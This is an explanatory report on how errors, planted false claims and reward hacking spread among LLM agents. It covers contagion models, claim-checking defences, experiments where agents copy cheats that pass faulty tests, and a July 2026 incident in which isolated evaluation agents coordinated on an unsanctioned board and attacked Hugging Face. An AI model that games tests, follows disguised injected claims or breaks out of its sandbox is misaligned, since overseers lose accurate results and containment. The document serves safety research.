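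The arrangements also differed in more than their connections. The star had an orchestrator and four specialists, while the chain and the mesh had four agents and no orchestrator. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, warn that changing the architecture often alters several features at once, and that the same architecture may raise or lower risk depending on the models, roles and protocols. A cleaner test of the hidden-purpose explanation would keep the star the same except for adding the user's original request to every instruction a specialist receives.

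## How errors and cheating spread between agents that see each other's work

When agents read each other's work, whether a mistake dies out or takes over depends on how readily they accept what they read, how often they drop a false claim, and who reads whom. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines these factors in a model like those epidemiologists use for infectious disease.

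### A threshold for spreading errors

The model follows a single false claim, such as the desk price of $370 in the invoice example. In each round, an agent that has accepted the claim has a probability β of passing it to any one agent that reads its output. It also has a probability δ of dropping the claim, perhaps because it checks the invoice. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim after round t, then

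s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [1 − Π_j (1 − β a_ij s_j(t))]

where a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 if it doesn't. The square brackets contain the chance that at least one source persuades the agent. For example, if β is 0.1 and an agent reads three others that all hold the claim, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if βρ is greater than δ and dies out if βρ is smaller. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network. If an agent with an error handed one copy to each of its readers and kept none, and the readers did the same in each following round, the number of copies would grow by a factor of ρ per round in the long run.

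When seven agents all read each other, each copy becomes six in the next round, so the radius is 6. In a star, a copy at the centre also becomes six, but those six can only spread back to the centre, so the number grows sixfold every two rounds, or by a factor of √6 ≈ 2.45 per round. The table shows how much correction each arrangement needs if β is 0.1.

| Seven agents | Spectral radius | Share of mistaken agents that must recover each round |
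|---|---|---|
| All read each other | 6 | more than 60% |
| Star with two-way links | 2.45 | more than 24% |
| Line with two-way links | 1.85 | more than 18% |
| One-way chain | 0 | any |
| Isolated | 0 | any |

Errors therefore cannot spread between separate voters, although several may still make the same mistake for the same reason. A blackboard that everyone reads connects agents as in the first row and needs much stronger correction. With more than 11 agents, the required share would exceed 100%, so no rate of correction could prevent an error's early growth. The model may underestimate the risk from blackboards, because it assumes that an agent stops spreading a claim after dropping it, whereas an entry on a board stays readable.

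The spectral radius shows whether an error can multiply, and it is 0 for a one-way chain because copies of the error never return to an earlier agent. An error can still travel down the chain to the last agent, which may be the one that pays the invoice. If each agent acts once and passes the error on 90% of the time, an error at the first of seven agents reaches the last with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%.

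### How well the model fits

Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. By the last round, the codeword reached 100% of agents in a star, 98% when all five read each other and 92% in a one-way chain. Curves fitted to the spread typically missed the observed averages by 3 to 7 percentage points, but by about 17 points on records of real attacks, where the false claim was part of a task.

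The close fit to the codeword data is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers adjusted two numbers to match four later observations for each arrangement. A meaningless codeword gives agents no reason to correct anything, and the fitted δ never rose above 0.025. All the two-way networks were therefore far above the threshold, so the experiment could not show whether errors die out below it. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

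The results also cast doubt on the ranking in the table. The fitted β was 0.67 in the star but only 0.37 when everyone read everyone. Multiplying these by the spectral radii for five agents (2 and 4) gives 1.34 and 1.48, which are nearly equal. Agents that read more messages may pay less attention to each one. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) highlights this distinction, since epidemic models have different thresholds when contact is divided among neighbours. If every agent splits a fixed amount of attention equally among the agents it reads, the radius becomes 1 for the full mesh, the star and the two-way line. A star then has no advantage over an open board, though isolating agents still helps.

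### Where the error starts and how it is worded

In a second test, Xie and colleagues used six existing frameworks for building agent teams and put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even though some teams included a reviewer. In the sixth, a chain, 89% of agents did.

In star networks, how far an error spread depended strongly on where it started. An error placed at the centre reached every agent in both star frameworks tested, while one that started with a worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. This agrees with the earlier persuasion experiments, in which an attacker at the centre did the most harm.

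The wording of a false claim also mattered. A bare false claim inserted into a message rarely reached the final result, but the same kind of claim presented as company policy succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. A value of β measured on honest mistakes could therefore badly underestimate the risk from a deliberate lie.

### Detecting a false claim and blocking it

Xie and colleagues built a defence that screens messages between agents without changing how the agents are connected. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that agree with the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender for correction. For uncertain claims, the mode that uses the fewest resources adds a warning label, the balanced mode checks those from influential agents, and the strict mode checks them all.

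The table gives averages over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. AGrail is an existing guard that screens whole messages.

| Defence | Results free of the false claim | Results both free of it and usable | Tokens per usable, clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Claim checking, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
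| Claim checking, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim checking, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Self-review, the closest of these to reflexion, did well only against bare claims. Against disguised claims, it kept 1% to 19% of results clean. The claim checker could consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so it didn't have to rely on the agents' own judgement. A company whose records don't cover a claim would get less protection. Even in the experiment, the cheapest mode kept only 58% of results clean in one combination of framework and attack.

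Removing parts of the defence showed that detection alone achieves little. When the checker could flag claims but not block them or send them back, 3.1% of results were clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The flagging also used nearly five times as many tokens as the undefended system.

With the defence switched on, the fitted model still put both teams examined above the threshold. In a star of four agents, the cheapest mode cut the spread rate β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the error reached 18% of agents instead of 80%. However, the estimated recovery rate δ was 0, so the defence slowed the error without giving agents a way to recover from it. The error might spread further in a team that works for much longer.

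### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can also copy behaviour that their instructions forbid. One example is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how reward hacking spreads, with the design and predictions filed before the data were collected. The experiments covered 20,111 agent sessions, about 80% of which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

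Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. A test of an adding program might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer, although every agent had instructions not to.

Team members could open a file showing their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a live record, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

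In the opening round, 33% of team members cheated even though the file was still empty and they had no earlier cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and no such sentence.

To find out why agents copied, Vaid planted the same cheat in the record and varied what the agents read about it. The table combines several experiments with gpt-5.6-luna, so small differences between rows mean little.

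| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, and a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest agent in the team chat | 82% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat with no label, and a warning in the team chat | 21% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

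Agents seem to have treated a cheat's acceptance as permission to copy it, and they often cited that acceptance in their written reasoning. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because most agents also copied a cheat that the automatic check had labelled as rejected. The record also gave them working code for a test that no honest program could pass.

### What this means for boards and critics

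The AI reviewer is the closest thing in the study to a blackboard critic. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated. That is far fewer than copied an accepted cheat, but still about five times the rate among agents working alone. The reviewer left rejected code where other agents could read it, and Vaid did not test whether removing it would stop the copying. Flagging without blocking worked poorly in Xie and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that a critic on a blackboard should be able to withhold an entry as well as mark it.

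An objection posted on the board may not be enough either. In one experiment, 78 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat even when the record also showed an honest agent's note explaining why it had stopped work, compared with 81 without the note. Warnings in the team chat worked much better if they arrived before anything was accepted. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before then.

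Cheating became less common without the earlier context. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again when they moved on to a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Replacing agents between tasks may therefore reduce cheating, provided that the new agents don't inherit the old record.

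### One cheater among 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could read six neighbours' code from the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, another 64 always submitted correct code, and none of the code was labelled. Such a network has a spectral radius of 6, the same as a group of seven agents that all read each other. In the epidemic model, early growth depends on how many others each agent reads, so dividing a large organisation into small neighbourhoods does not prevent that growth.

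On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

The comparison of agents with and without cheating neighbours is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Agents with cheating neighbours may also have seen more failed honest attempts, which alone raised cheating from 0% to 14% in a separate test. The spread also depended on the task, as none of the 3,055 agents working on a second problem cheated.

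Models differed as much as tasks did. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Newer OpenAI models may also do better than gpt-5.6-luna. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs in a benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan. But a low overall rate does not prove that a model resists bad examples, since gpt-5.6-luna also cheated in only 7% of cases when it worked alone.

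### When honest solutions dilute the cheats

A second team found a threshold for cheating that depends on how hard the task is. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained two small models until they habitually tricked the program that tested their code. Untrained agents then read some of this code, written for other problems, before solving new ones. In a chain, each later agent read passing code from the one before. If a small share of the passing code contains cheats, the share grows from one agent to the next when

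kθ / u > 1

where k is the number of examples an agent reads, θ is the chance that it cheats after reading exactly one bad example, and u is the chance that it passes when all its examples are honest. Suppose an agent reads five examples and θ is 0.1. If it can pass 80% of problems honestly, the ratio is 0.63 and cheating fades. If it can pass only 40%, the ratio is 1.25 and cheating spreads, because there is less honest code to dilute it.

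The experiments followed this pattern. Across all problems, honest code generally diluted the cheats along the chain. On hard problems, cheating persisted in several chains after its original source was gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, cheating increased in some of these chains, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and persuasive.

Crowdsourcing had the same weakness. Four agents, one of them trained to cheat, solved each problem separately, and an aggregator read their code and test results before writing the final program. If at least one honest program had passed the tests, the final program almost never contained a cheat. If only the cheater's program had passed, the aggregator sometimes kept the cheat, most often when it was Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

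Repeated feedback, which reflexion relies on, could also make cheating more likely. GPT-5.5 cheated in fewer than 1% of its first attempts after reading bad examples. With examples from the same source, it cheated in up to 25% of cases when its first attempt failed and it received the test report and more chances. Asking agents to review their own code reduced cheating for every model tested but seldom eliminated it. Separate reviewers blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers approved more cheats when they could see that the code had passed its tests, so a critic may do better if it judges the work before seeing the score.

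### The July 2026 incident

In these experiments, researchers decided which agents could read each other's work. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work in complete isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

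These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the independent evaluator METR. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Like the agents in Vaid's study, they had no honest way to pass. They used the board mainly to look for ways to fool the scoring system, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to try to learn how the scoring worked.

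Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% once one agent showed that an attack method worked. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but very few held back. The investigators found one agent that identified the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in the investigation, quotes another agent's reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

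This looks like the copying in Vaid's experiments, but the incident had no control group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% figure therefore describes agents that were probably more willing to cheat than average. Training may have contributed too. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and encourages them to pursue goals together.

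The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI, had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and acknowledged that their data was missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators wrote that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Like a badly run blackboard, the board let anyone post under any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking signatures. But at least one agent appears to have trusted a signed message without checking it.

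### Checking that voters are really separate

The incident matters for crowdsourcing because the calculations for independent votes assume that agents cannot read each other's answers. If seven voters secretly share everything, the spectral radius rises from 0 to 6, although the documented design stays the same. The aggregator would still receive seven answers and might treat their agreement as strong evidence.

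Closing one channel does not prevent agents from opening others. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on July 6 and restarted experiments the next day, and by the evening of July 8 agents were using new ones. One agent independently founded the main board a few hours after others had set up another. Agents running similar models can evidently find the same gap on their own, so a weakness that one discovers may soon connect many. In September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

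A team that relies on separate votes could test whether they are separate with the codeword method that Xie and colleagues used to measure spread. Each voter would receive a different random codeword in its instructions, and a monitor would search the other voters' messages, files and answers for it. A match would show that information had leaked. Finding no match would be weaker evidence of separation, because an agent can pass on an answer without the codeword. The monitor would therefore also need to watch every service that more than one voter can reach.
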